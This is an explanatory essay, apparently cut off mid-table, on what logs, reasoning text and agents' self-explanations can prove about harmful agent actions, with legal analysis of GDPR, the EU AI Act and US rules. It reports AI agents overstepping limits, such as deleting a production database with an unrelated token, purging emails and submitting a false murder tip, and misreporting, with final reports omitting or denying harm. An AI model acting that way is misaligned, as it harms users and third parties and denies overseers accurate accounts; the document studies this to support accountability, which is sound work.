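# Explaining what LLM agents did: logs, reports and self-explanations as evidence for regulators and affected people

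## The records and accounts an LLM agent produces

An LLM agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on the results. These agents edit code, answer mail, fill in web forms and move money. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 199 verified incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an action the agent chose caused harm or served an attacker. In 72 of them the harm happened in the wild, and the rest came from demonstrations, evaluations and threat reports.

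A regulator investigating such an event, or a customer who lost something in it, usually cannot read the agent's code or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). They can instead get a log of the agent's actions, the text the model wrote while working, its closing message, the explanation it gives when asked, or a description that another system writes afterwards. Each of these may or may not match what the agent did or what caused the agent to do it, and evidence on one of these questions often doesn't settle the other.

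### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, a password-like string that lets a program send commands to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the cloud company hosting the data. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the storage volume that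 held the production database, along with the backups stored on it.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and wrote that nothing had warned PocketOS that it could also delete data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane complained that Railway's tokens had no scopes at all, but Abdelwahab listed narrower scopes that a user could have picked, while conceding that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

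The people harmed had never used the agent. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked every later reservation and signup. The payment processor Stripe kept billing the newest client firms for accounts that no longer existed. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduced a message from Crane, dated 27 April, announcing that Railway had recovered the data. It also noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic seemed to have made a statement. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions through its API.

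Crane published the delete command, with the token masked, and the agent's full written answer when asked why it had run it. The answer listed the rules the agent had broken, and Crane presented it as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a long review discussing what appears to be the same case, pointed out that the public account neither reconstructed nor audited the instructions that had reached the agent before the deletion. The agent's operating mode is also unclear. A commenter on Hacker News, the technology forum, quoted a further post in which Crane wrote that the agent had been in "plan mode", which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves. Other commenters doubted that it had been in that mode. The session's transcript would probably show which mode was active.

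### How an agent works, and where each record arises

A language model produces text and nothing else. The deleting, sending and paying is the work of the harness, the software around the model, which goes through the same cycle many times in a session:

1. The harness assembles the model's input, called the context. It contains a system prompt with standing rules, descriptions of the available tools, the user's task, and the session so far.
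2. The model writes. Often it begins with reasoning text, working through the problem in words. Then it produces either a tool call, which is a piece of text naming a tool and its arguments, or a closing message.
3. The harness reads the tool call, asks the user for approval if its settings require that, and carries the call out.
4. The harness adds the result to the context: the contents of a file, an error message, a reply from a remote service.
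5. The cycle starts again, unless the model has written its closing message.

Wang and colleagues use a very simple test harness. The model gives one action per turn in a fixed format, or a message marked as done, and the session stops after at most 10 to 26 turns. By Crane's account, the PocketOS session would have included a step that returned the credential error, a file search that brought the token into the context, and a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) that contained the delete request. The harness ran that command, which sent the request to Railway's server, and the server checked the token and carried out the deletion. Every account of the session starts from some point in this cycle.

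| Account | Who writes it | When | From what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The harness; often also the service that receives the call | As each call happens | The call, its result and the time |
| Reasoning text | The model | Before it answers or acts | The context up to that moment |
| Final report | The model | When it stops work | The context at the end of the session |
| Self-explanation | The model | After someone asks | The remaining context, plus the question |
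| Account by another system | A different model, or an ordinary program | Usually after the session | Whatever log, transcript or system state it receives |

The main reason to start from the action log is that the harness writes it as each call happens, without needing a language model to compose it. The log can still lack detail. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines the case of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that purged emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. If the harness had recorded the user's consent as data, and the agent had deleted each message through a dedicated tool, a checker could have flagged every unapproved deletion. If the agent had used a shell command instead, the checker could have flagged only one unapproved command, not the individual emails. The PocketOS deletion used a similar kind of command, though it was a single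 command that was easy to read.

The service that receives the agent's call keeps its own record, which the agent does not control. Abdelwahab explained that Railway's server responded to the agent as it would have to an automated deployment script, so a server-side record would identify the token and the command but not, by itself, who or what was using them. Linking the call to an agent also requires the harness's log.

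A transcript combines the action log with the agent's messages and reasoning text, in order. Reasoning text has an advantage over everything else the model writes about an action because it comes before there is an outcome to excuse. But it may not mention a hazard even when the agent has seen evidence of it. Wang and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.6-sol, read the transcripts of 164 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash had caused harm. In 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool output that showed the hazard. The agent's text did not name the hazard before the harmful step in any of the 164 sessions. In 15 sessions, the agent quoted the evidence but did not treat it as a risk.

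The model that did the work also writes the final report to the user. In the same experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. Because the agents' reports were so unreliable, Wang and colleagues gave them no weight. Instead, a program inspected the files, databases, outgoing mail and network logs after each session to determine whether harm had occurred. The program's verdict is also an account by another system, but a minimal one. GPT-5.6-sol's reading of the transcripts is a fuller account, but the model may misjudge what it reads.

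Unlike a final report, a self-explanation is written because someone asks for it, often after something has gone wrong. The question becomes part of the context from which the model writes, and some of the earlier context may be gone by then. In the OpenClaw case, the user attributed the deletions to the agent summarising its conversation history and losing an instruction to wait for approval. An explanation written after such a summary could hardly mention the lost instruction. On Hacker News, the argument over PocketOS was largely about what information the model could draw on. One commenter held that a model asked for its reasons just generates plausible text from the prompt. Another answered that, within the same session, the agent can still consult its earlier reasoning text. They can both be right, since a model may misreport its earlier reasoning even when it can consult it.

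Different readers need different things from these records. The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) lists three questions users ask about an agent's result: why they got it, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. It distinguishes interpretability, which is insight into a model's internal mechanisms and mostly serves developers and auditors, from explainability, which means giving reasons afterwards in terms users can follow. It proposes a standard bundle for each outcome, the "Minimal Explanation Packet", which includes a summary of the plan, the tool calls with their results, and cryptographic fingerprints of the evidence. The survey reports no trial of the packet in a working system, so its usefulness to an auditor or a customer is unproven.

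### What the PocketOS explanation claims

The agent's answer to Crane contains different kinds of claims, though it reads as a single admission. Evidence that can check one kind is often useless for checking another.

Most of these claims are about events. The agent wrote that Crane never asked it to delete anything, that it did not check whether staging and production shared the volume, and that it did not read Railway's documentation beforehand. It also quoted a standing rule against running destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of code, unless the user explicitly requests them. A full transcript could confirm or refute all of this. The claims about omissions are the hardest to check, because confirming that the agent did not read the documentation requires a log of every page and file it opened. Checking the rule would require the system prompt and the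 project's own rule files. Crane wrote that the quoted rules were consistent with both, but did not reproduce either. Read literally, the rule covers git commands, and the deletion was a call to Railway's API. The agent's statement that it had violated every principle it was given therefore depends on its own broad reading of the rule.

There is less independent confirmation than the press coverage suggests. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* printed most of the same text, but it drew on Crane's post, so it doesn't independently confirm it. Railway independently confirms only the command and the token.

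In a few sentences, the agent gave reasons for what it did. It wrote that it had guessed a deletion in staging would affect only staging, and that it deleted the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch. A log can cast doubt on a stated reason. For example, if the log showed that the agent had opened a page saying the volume served production, its claim to have guessed would be doubtful. But a log can seldom establish which reason was the real one, because many reasons lead to the same command. Reasoning text from just before the call would be better evidence because the model wrote it before anyone asked for an explanation, though it too could omit whatever led the model to delete the volume. Learning more requires experiments on the model, either changing its context and observing what it does or measuring its internal activity.

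An agent's stated reasons can also spread into other people's accounts. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated". A record of API calls could not show this, so it presumably came from the agent's own explanation, via Crane's post. The entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, is worded more carefully, giving the task, the token, the deletion and the firms affected, qualified with "reportedly", and leaving out the motive.

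The remaining claims are about what would have happened otherwise. The agent wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. This is a judgement about duty, but it implies that a harmless fix was available, and the whole passage suggests that the agent would have held back if it had checked. Logs record only what happened, so testing these claims requires a re-run.

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest recipe. They treat an incident report as a causal claim: an agent does the harm $h$ more often when a hazard $H$ is present than when it is absent. For a model $M$ the size of the effect is

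$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)],$$

where $do$ means that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of waiting to observe it. They rebuild the incident offline in two versions that should differ only in the hazard, run the model several times in each, and compare the rates. One of their cases is the Replit incident of July 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database during a declared freeze on changes. The hazard there is a test suite that shares a database with the live site, and in the matched control the tests use a temporary database instead. Across 108 such replications, agents built on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the controls.

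They also tested individual steps by cutting 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and having the same model choose that step again five times, first with the context unchanged and then with one thing edited. In 118 sessions, at least one edit removed the harm, which they defined as at least halving the harm rate when a neutral note of equal length did not. For PocketOS, the natural edit would be to add a line to the last tool output stating that the volume also serves production.

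Related experiments cast doubt on the explanation's suggestion that the line would certainly have stopped the agent. They re-ran whole sessions with a note after each tool output. When the note stated only the fact of the hazard, the harm rate was still 58% to 82%. Adding the consequence cut it to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it remained as high as 62% for other models. Restating the rule in the user's message left the rate at 67% to 80%. In 42 of the 208 harmful sessions, the agent had seen the hazard and repeated the step at least four times in five, and no edit halved the harm. There is therefore some reason to doubt an agent that says it erred because it didn't check. These rates come from rebuilt scenarios and particular models, so they can't establish what Claude Opus 4.6 would have done on 24 April. Testing that properly would require the original context, and Wang and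 colleagues found that public reports seldom include the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harm.

Some claims about what could happen are easier to test. After Replit's agent deleted data, it told the user that a rollback was impossible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) recounts that the platform's rollback then restored the data.

### Four standards for judging an account

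An account is accurate to the log if its claims about events match the recorded actions. This is the most mechanical of the standards to apply.

The standard for claims about reasons is faithfulness, which means that the stated reason matches what in the model's computation produced the action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference, though it was written about language-processing models before agents of the present kind existed. It defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and a plausible explanation as one that convinces people. A plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. For example, a separate text generator can learn to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations written by humans. Its output will tend to persuade people, but nothing in its training ties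 it to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that explanations that are plausible but unfaithful might be the worst case. They described a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and believes it shows how the model reached its result.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, a point they think many evaluations had missed. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, and so do tests of whether explanations help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the punctuation highlights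 would alert them to errors, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning.

How, then, does anyone test for it? Researchers use stand-ins, and Jacovi and Goldberg traced the existing tests to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so near-identical cases with the same output should get matching explanations.
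- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. This licenses experiments that delete the words an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes.

None of the three is secure, and Jacovi and Goldberg did not necessarily endorse them. They noted that researchers mostly used them to disprove faithfulness by counterexample, which is too easy because every explanation simplifies and so must be wrong for some inputs. They called instead for measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. That seems the right approach for agents, since a method might be good enough to explain why an agent opened a file but worthless for explaining why it deleted a database.

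An account is complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered to the action or to the person asking about it. Completeness therefore depends on who is asking more than the other standards do. For example, an engineer and a stranded car renter will disagree about what a complete account must include.

An account can meet any one of these standards and fail another. Four invented accounts, three of them variations on PocketOS, show how:

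- "The agent sent one authenticated delete request to Railway." This is accurate to the log and badly incomplete, with no word about production data or the origin of the token.
- A long statement covers the token, the volume, the backups and every firm affected, then adds that the user approved the deletion. It is complete, and inaccurate on the point a court would care about most.
- Suppose re-runs showed that the agent deleted the volume only when the file with the token came up early in its search results. An account giving that as the cause would be faithful, and most rental managers would take it for an evasion.
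- The highlighting system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined is plausible whenever the model is right, and unfaithful always.

The explanation that Crane published is strongest on plausibility. It is blunt and self-accusing, quotes a rule, and offers no excuse beyond carelessness, which is how a contrite employee might write. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributed the tone to the obsequious models that agents share with consumer chatbots. Outsiders can check little of the explanation's accuracy, but what they can check holds up. Its faithfulness is unknown because nobody has published a test of it.

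The agent's explanation is weakest on completeness. It omits the search for a token, the unrelated file and the use of a credential that PocketOS had created for another purpose, all of which are central to Crane's and Railway's accounts. It also omits the backups and the rental firms. A firm with a queue at its desk on Saturday morning needed a list of its bookings. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct these lists from payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails, records the agent had no part in.

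## What regulators and affected people are entitled to know

People outside the organisation that runs an agent may need to know that an agent acted, what it did, the reasons for any decision, and the grounds on which they could contest that decision. Legislators have mostly written the corresponding legal duties for decisions about a particular person, such as refusing a loan. These duties fit less well when an agent deletes a database or sends a false report, and the people affected may have to rely on whatever the organisation chooses to tell them.

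### A refused application for housing benefit

In an invented case, a city housing agency in an EU country uses an LLM agent to screen applications for housing benefit. When Ms Novak applies, the agent reads her form, queries the population register, goes through three months of her bank statements and calculates an income of €2,050 a month. The limit is €1,900, so it drafts a refusal, which an official approves in a batch of forty. Novak earns €1,450 a month, but the agent counted a single €600 payment of holiday pay as monthly income.

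If the letter gives "income too high" as the reason, Novak will suspect a mistake but can't identify it. She needs the figure of €2,050 and the items that went into it. With those on one page, she could quickly write a good appeal. The full transcript would probably help her less, because she would have to find one line about holiday pay among dozens of tool calls.

The agent has probably made the same mistake with other people's holiday pay, which is a larger problem for the agency. A regulator would also want to see approved applications, because refusals alone can't show whether the agent treats similar people differently.

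| | Novak | The agency | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That an agent assessed her application | That the provider has changed the model or found a fault in it | That the agency uses the agent, and that a serious fault has occurred |
| Facts | The documents the agent read and the income it calculated | The transcript, the model version and the instructions in force that day | Logs from many cases, including approvals |
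| Reasons | The rule and the figure that failed it | Whether the stated reason holds up when staff re-run the case | Whether anything the letters leave out changes results |
| Means of challenge | A deadline, and an official who can reverse the refusal | A way to find and correct every case with the same error | The power to demand records and order corrections |

The agency can't meet these needs by asking the agent to explain itself. Neely (2026), writing as a business adviser in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, says such an explanation is worth very little in a dispute, where the other side will ask who authorised the action, within what limits, and what happened. Neely describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent was allowed to process refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and software outside the model stopped a $40 one.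 The housing agency could set a similar limit by letting the agent approve applications but requiring an official's decision before it sends a refusal. The record would then show whether the limit held, regardless of what the agent later wrote.

### The explanation an applicant can demand under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Article 22 allows them only on the basis of a contract, a law that authorises them, or the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

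Lawyers argued for years over whether this phrase amounted to a right to an explanation. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score the company disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

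The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It ruled that a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

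For Novak, that statement could be a single sentence saying that without the €600, the agent would have found her eligible. The ruling also suggests that the agency would fail in its duty if it sent her only the agent's transcript.

CK also wanted to check that the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK would need the formula, her value on each factor, the intervals within which different data received the same value, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court did not adopt this list. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access was therefore unlawful. Requiring companies to hand over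 the material gives the regulator a way to check an explanation that the affected person may be unable to check alone, but the process can be slow. CK had obtained an enforceable Austrian decision in October 2019, more than five years before the Court's ruling.

Novak might have trouble showing that Article 22 covers her, because an official approved the refusal. The Court's earlier SCHUFA ruling (2023) helps her somewhat. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises it as holding that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company supplied to another, but approving forty drafts at once looks like a similar reliance on automated output. If the official had gone through Novak's statements and redone the sum, the agency could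 argue that a human had made the decision and that it owed her no explanation of the agent's logic under Article 22.

### Records and explanations under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, covers that situation. Article 86, which RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces, applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so the right still applies when a human makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility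 for essential benefits, so Novak's case is clearly within its subject matter.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Before the Act's adoption, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concluded in an opinion piece that the Act could still be useful even if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. The Court has now confirmed the GDPR right, so Article 86 mainly helps people in Novak's position when an official has taken a real part in the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not mention a challenge, so that reading will need support from regulators or courts.

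The Act's provisions on records mainly serve regulators and the companies themselves:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
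- Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer for the logs that it controls. It also requires a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to tell those people so.

Article 21 requires a provider to give a competent authority access to logs on reasoned request. Novak has no such right under these articles. Article 12 does not specify that an agent's log must contain its reasoning text, or even each tool call. It sets detailed minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Two agencies could therefore both keep lawful logs of the same agent, but only one might be able to show where the €600 went. The six-month minimum is also short for benefits disputes. If an audit found the holiday-pay error ten months later, the logs might be gone, unless national rules on administrative files required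 the agency to keep them.

Most of this is not yet binding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the compliance date for stand-alone high-risk systems under Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists access to essential services among the affected fields, and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Some existing systems will have longer, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities' existing high-risk systems until August 2030 to comply.

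It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay applies to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, and does not change the dates of obligations that the amendments do not specifically address. Articles 12, 19 and 26 are in those sections, but according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right to explanation is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer could answer that Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in Chapter III, Section 1, so no system can yet trigger Article 86. That argument seems reasonable, and until a court or the Commission rejects it, an applicant refused in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

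### American rules on reasons and incidents

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR right. Lenders have long had to explain credit refusals, some states have newer rules on automated decisions, and some state laws require AI developers to report serious incidents.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | What they must provide | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Creditors | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit, to the applicant | In force |
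| California's regulations on automated decision-making technology | Businesses under the state's consumer privacy law | Notice before use and, on request, the logic and outcome | Adopted in 2025; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most computationally expensive to train | A report of a critical safety incident, to the state, within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
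| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A report of a critical safety incident, to the state, within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The credit rules come closest to requiring an explanation that is true of the decision itself. Under Regulation B, a lender must do more than tell the applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. The official commentary requires the lender to give the actual reasons, even if the applicant would not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. The reasons must be factors that the person making the judgement actually reviewed or, if a scoring system produced the refusal, factors that the system actually scored, including every one that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without further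 explanation.

This works well for a scorecard, where a lender can see how many points the applicant lost on each factor. An LLM agent that reads a whole file produces no such list. A lender using one would need another way to find out which factors mattered, and asking the agent might not be enough.

California's regulations apply to significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, employment and healthcare. The consumer can ask how the technology processed their personal information to produce its output, and how the business used that output. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An official approving forty drafts in a batch might fail that test. But the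 regulations bind businesses, so an American in Novak's position, dealing with a public agency, would have to rely on benefits law and constitutional due process instead. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required notice of the reasons and a hearing before an agency stopped someone's welfare payments, though the case concerned existing recipients, not new applicants.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have a different purpose. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and similar events, and the RAISE Act largely follows it. Neither law would plausibly have covered the PocketOS deletion, and neither would help someone whom an agent had wrongly refused a benefit. The reports go to state officials, not to the people harmed, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records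 law. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state AI laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. An official could therefore receive a report on time and later find that nobody had saved the transcript needed to check it.

### Late notice: the false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a message through the Philadelphia police's website for tips about unsolved murders. The model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the page described no suspect and that the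 model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to the department's statement, reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police disclosed the incident themselves, before the general report that Anthropic was about to release, and called the delay "unacceptable".

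The site had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so the department deserves little credit for foresight and Anthropic deserves none. If the tip had gone through, detectives could have spent up to 81 days looking for a witness who did not exist. If they had later charged someone, a defence lawyer might have cited the sighting as evidence of another suspect.

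The police could not have worked out on their own that Claude had submitted the false tip. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the police were unaware of the incident until Anthropic told them, and then found the submission in the site's tip records. They already had the text, but nothing in it pointed to a model, and only Anthropic's records could connect it to Claude. Affected people in this position need notice before anything else, because they have no reason to look for facts or ask for an explanation of an event they don't know happened.

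Incident laws would not have prevented most of this delay even if they had covered the case, because their deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic learned of this one after 72 days. It gave notice nine days later, which would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit. Discovering the incident sooner would have required someone to be reading the agent's logs.

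Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip and several other kinds of unintended action, and states that the company notified each government agency involved. It mostly withholds the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are reasonable grounds for keeping the names from the public, but they also leave people affected less directly with little information. The police did not disclose which murder the tip concerned.

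On the day the report came out, the Trump administration instructed AI companies to notify those affected by incidents involving their models and to fix the problems, according to a Russian-language article by The Insider, which cited Bloomberg. Such notice is closer to what the Philadelphia police needed than a report to a state office. But an instruction is easier to withdraw than a statute, and it does not by itself give the affected party a right to sue.

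### Whether the law requires faithfulness

When nobody has written down the rule that a model follows, it is hard to say what an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" would have to match. One possible answer is the model's computation, which would make faithfulness a legal requirement. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person subject to a significant automated decision has a right to an explanation of it.
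2. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, and not others that could have produced the same result.
3. When an LLM agent makes the decision, the procedure actually applied is the computation in the model that turned the application into a refusal.
4. A stated reason that does not match this computation describes a procedure that the agent did not apply.
5. Therefore only a faithful explanation satisfies the duty.

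If this is right, an agency could not know that its refusal letters were lawful without first testing the model behind them, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful. The agency might have to stop using LLM agents for such decisions.

The first two premises rest on the Court's own words in *Dun & Bradstreet*. CK's complaint also supports them, because the company had given her an account of equal weighting that did not seem to fit the result that harmed her. The Court held that if the result implied by that account differed from the actual one, the company had to explain the difference and how the actual profiling had reached its result.

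The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. The Court observed that "logic" could cover a wide range of things, and drew on the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, which use words meaning "procedure" and "principles". It then rejected both the formula and the full list of steps as adequate explanations, but accepted that it might be enough to state how different data would have changed the result. Such a statement can be true whatever happens between the system's input and output, and someone can check it by running the system again with different data.

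A broader reply is that the law requires reasons that justify a decision and a fair chance to contest it, but has never required a description of the decision-maker's inner workings. Courts treat human officials this way. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision. A tribunal hearing Novak's appeal would ask whether her income exceeds the limit, and would care little about what the official had been thinking. The Court of Justice likewise said the right to information is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, and its press release on the case mentioned understanding the decision together with challenging it. Article 86 also fits this reply because it requires the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision, which an agency can do without claiming to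 know how the model works inside.

This reply is right about the purpose of the duty, but it goes too far if it means that any good justification will do. In a variant of the invented case, Novak really earns €2,050, and her file contains an old note from a caseworker who wrongly suspected that she had an undeclared partner. In practice the agent overlooks small excesses over the limit unless something in the file looks suspicious. When staff re-run the case without the note, it approves her. The refusal letter cites her income and the limit, which fully justify the refusal, but it leaves out the note, which is why she was refused when applicants with the same income got the benefit.

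*Dun & Bradstreet* gives her grounds to complain about that letter, because the note is personal data that affected the result, and the Court requires that she be able to understand which of her data the system used. Once she knew about the note, she could have it corrected. A similar letter from a lender would be a problem under Regulation B, which bars lenders from omitting a principal reason. Even the comparison with human officials supports her to some extent, because courts do sometimes, though seldom, reject an acceptable official reason when it does not appear to be the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court set aside a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the official reason appeared to be contrived.

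On the best reading, the law can require a stated reason to be causally true at the level of data and criteria. The factors in the letter must have made a difference to the decision, and the letter must include any other factor that mattered as much. This requirement is weaker than faithfulness because it does not cover how the model represented the note or when in its computation the refusal became likely. The agency could check its letter by deleting the note, removing the €600 and running the case several times each way.

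Such re-runs test only the factors someone thinks to change. If the agent were responding to Novak's surname, or to a phrase common among foreign applicants, the agency might never test for it. A regulator looking for discrimination therefore has more reason than a single applicant to want evidence from inside the model, or at least from very large numbers of varied cases.

When a human official signs a refusal, the reasons become the agency's own and a court can hold the agency to them, but an agent's explanation commits nobody until a person or organisation adopts it. Neely reports that in November 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when agents carry out tasks for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible. Under this approach, the agency would owe Novak its reasons, and the agent's explanation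 would be one piece of evidence about whether those reasons were true.

Much of what agents do involves no decision that an institution would want to adopt. O'Keefe and Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) opens with such cases from 2026, including OpenAI agents that broke into systems at the AI hosting platform Hugging Face, others that attacked the software service RubyGems, and the Philadelphia tip. It argues that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not gain capability by giving up the ability to scrutinise their systems. The RubyGems attack illustrates the concern, since it took place in May and independent researchers discovered it only months later.

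The police and the public want to know why the model sent a false murder tip and whether it will happen again. The reply about justifying reasons doesn't help much here, because nobody is offering to justify the tip. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic said that Claude seemed from the transcript to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but that this view might change with further analysis. Claude had been told not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but it had not been told not to submit forms. This explanation is plausible and suggests an obvious fix. But the police cannot test it without the transcript, and Anthropic's own confidence in it depends on how far the transcript reflects what led the model to act.

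## Action logs as evidence of what happened

How much an action log proves about what an agent did depends on what its entries contain, how much of the agent's activity it includes, and whether anyone could have changed it afterwards.

### What a log entry should contain

Suppose the housing agency kept a log of the session in which its agent assessed Ms Novak. The log starts with the facts that apply to the whole session: the model version (4.1), the account the agent used (agent-2) and the instruction, "Assess application 7731 against the income limit of €1,900". The entries are listed below these facts.

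| Time | Account | Tool call and arguments | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | agent-2 | Read form: application 7731 | One adult, declared income €1,450 a month | Not needed |
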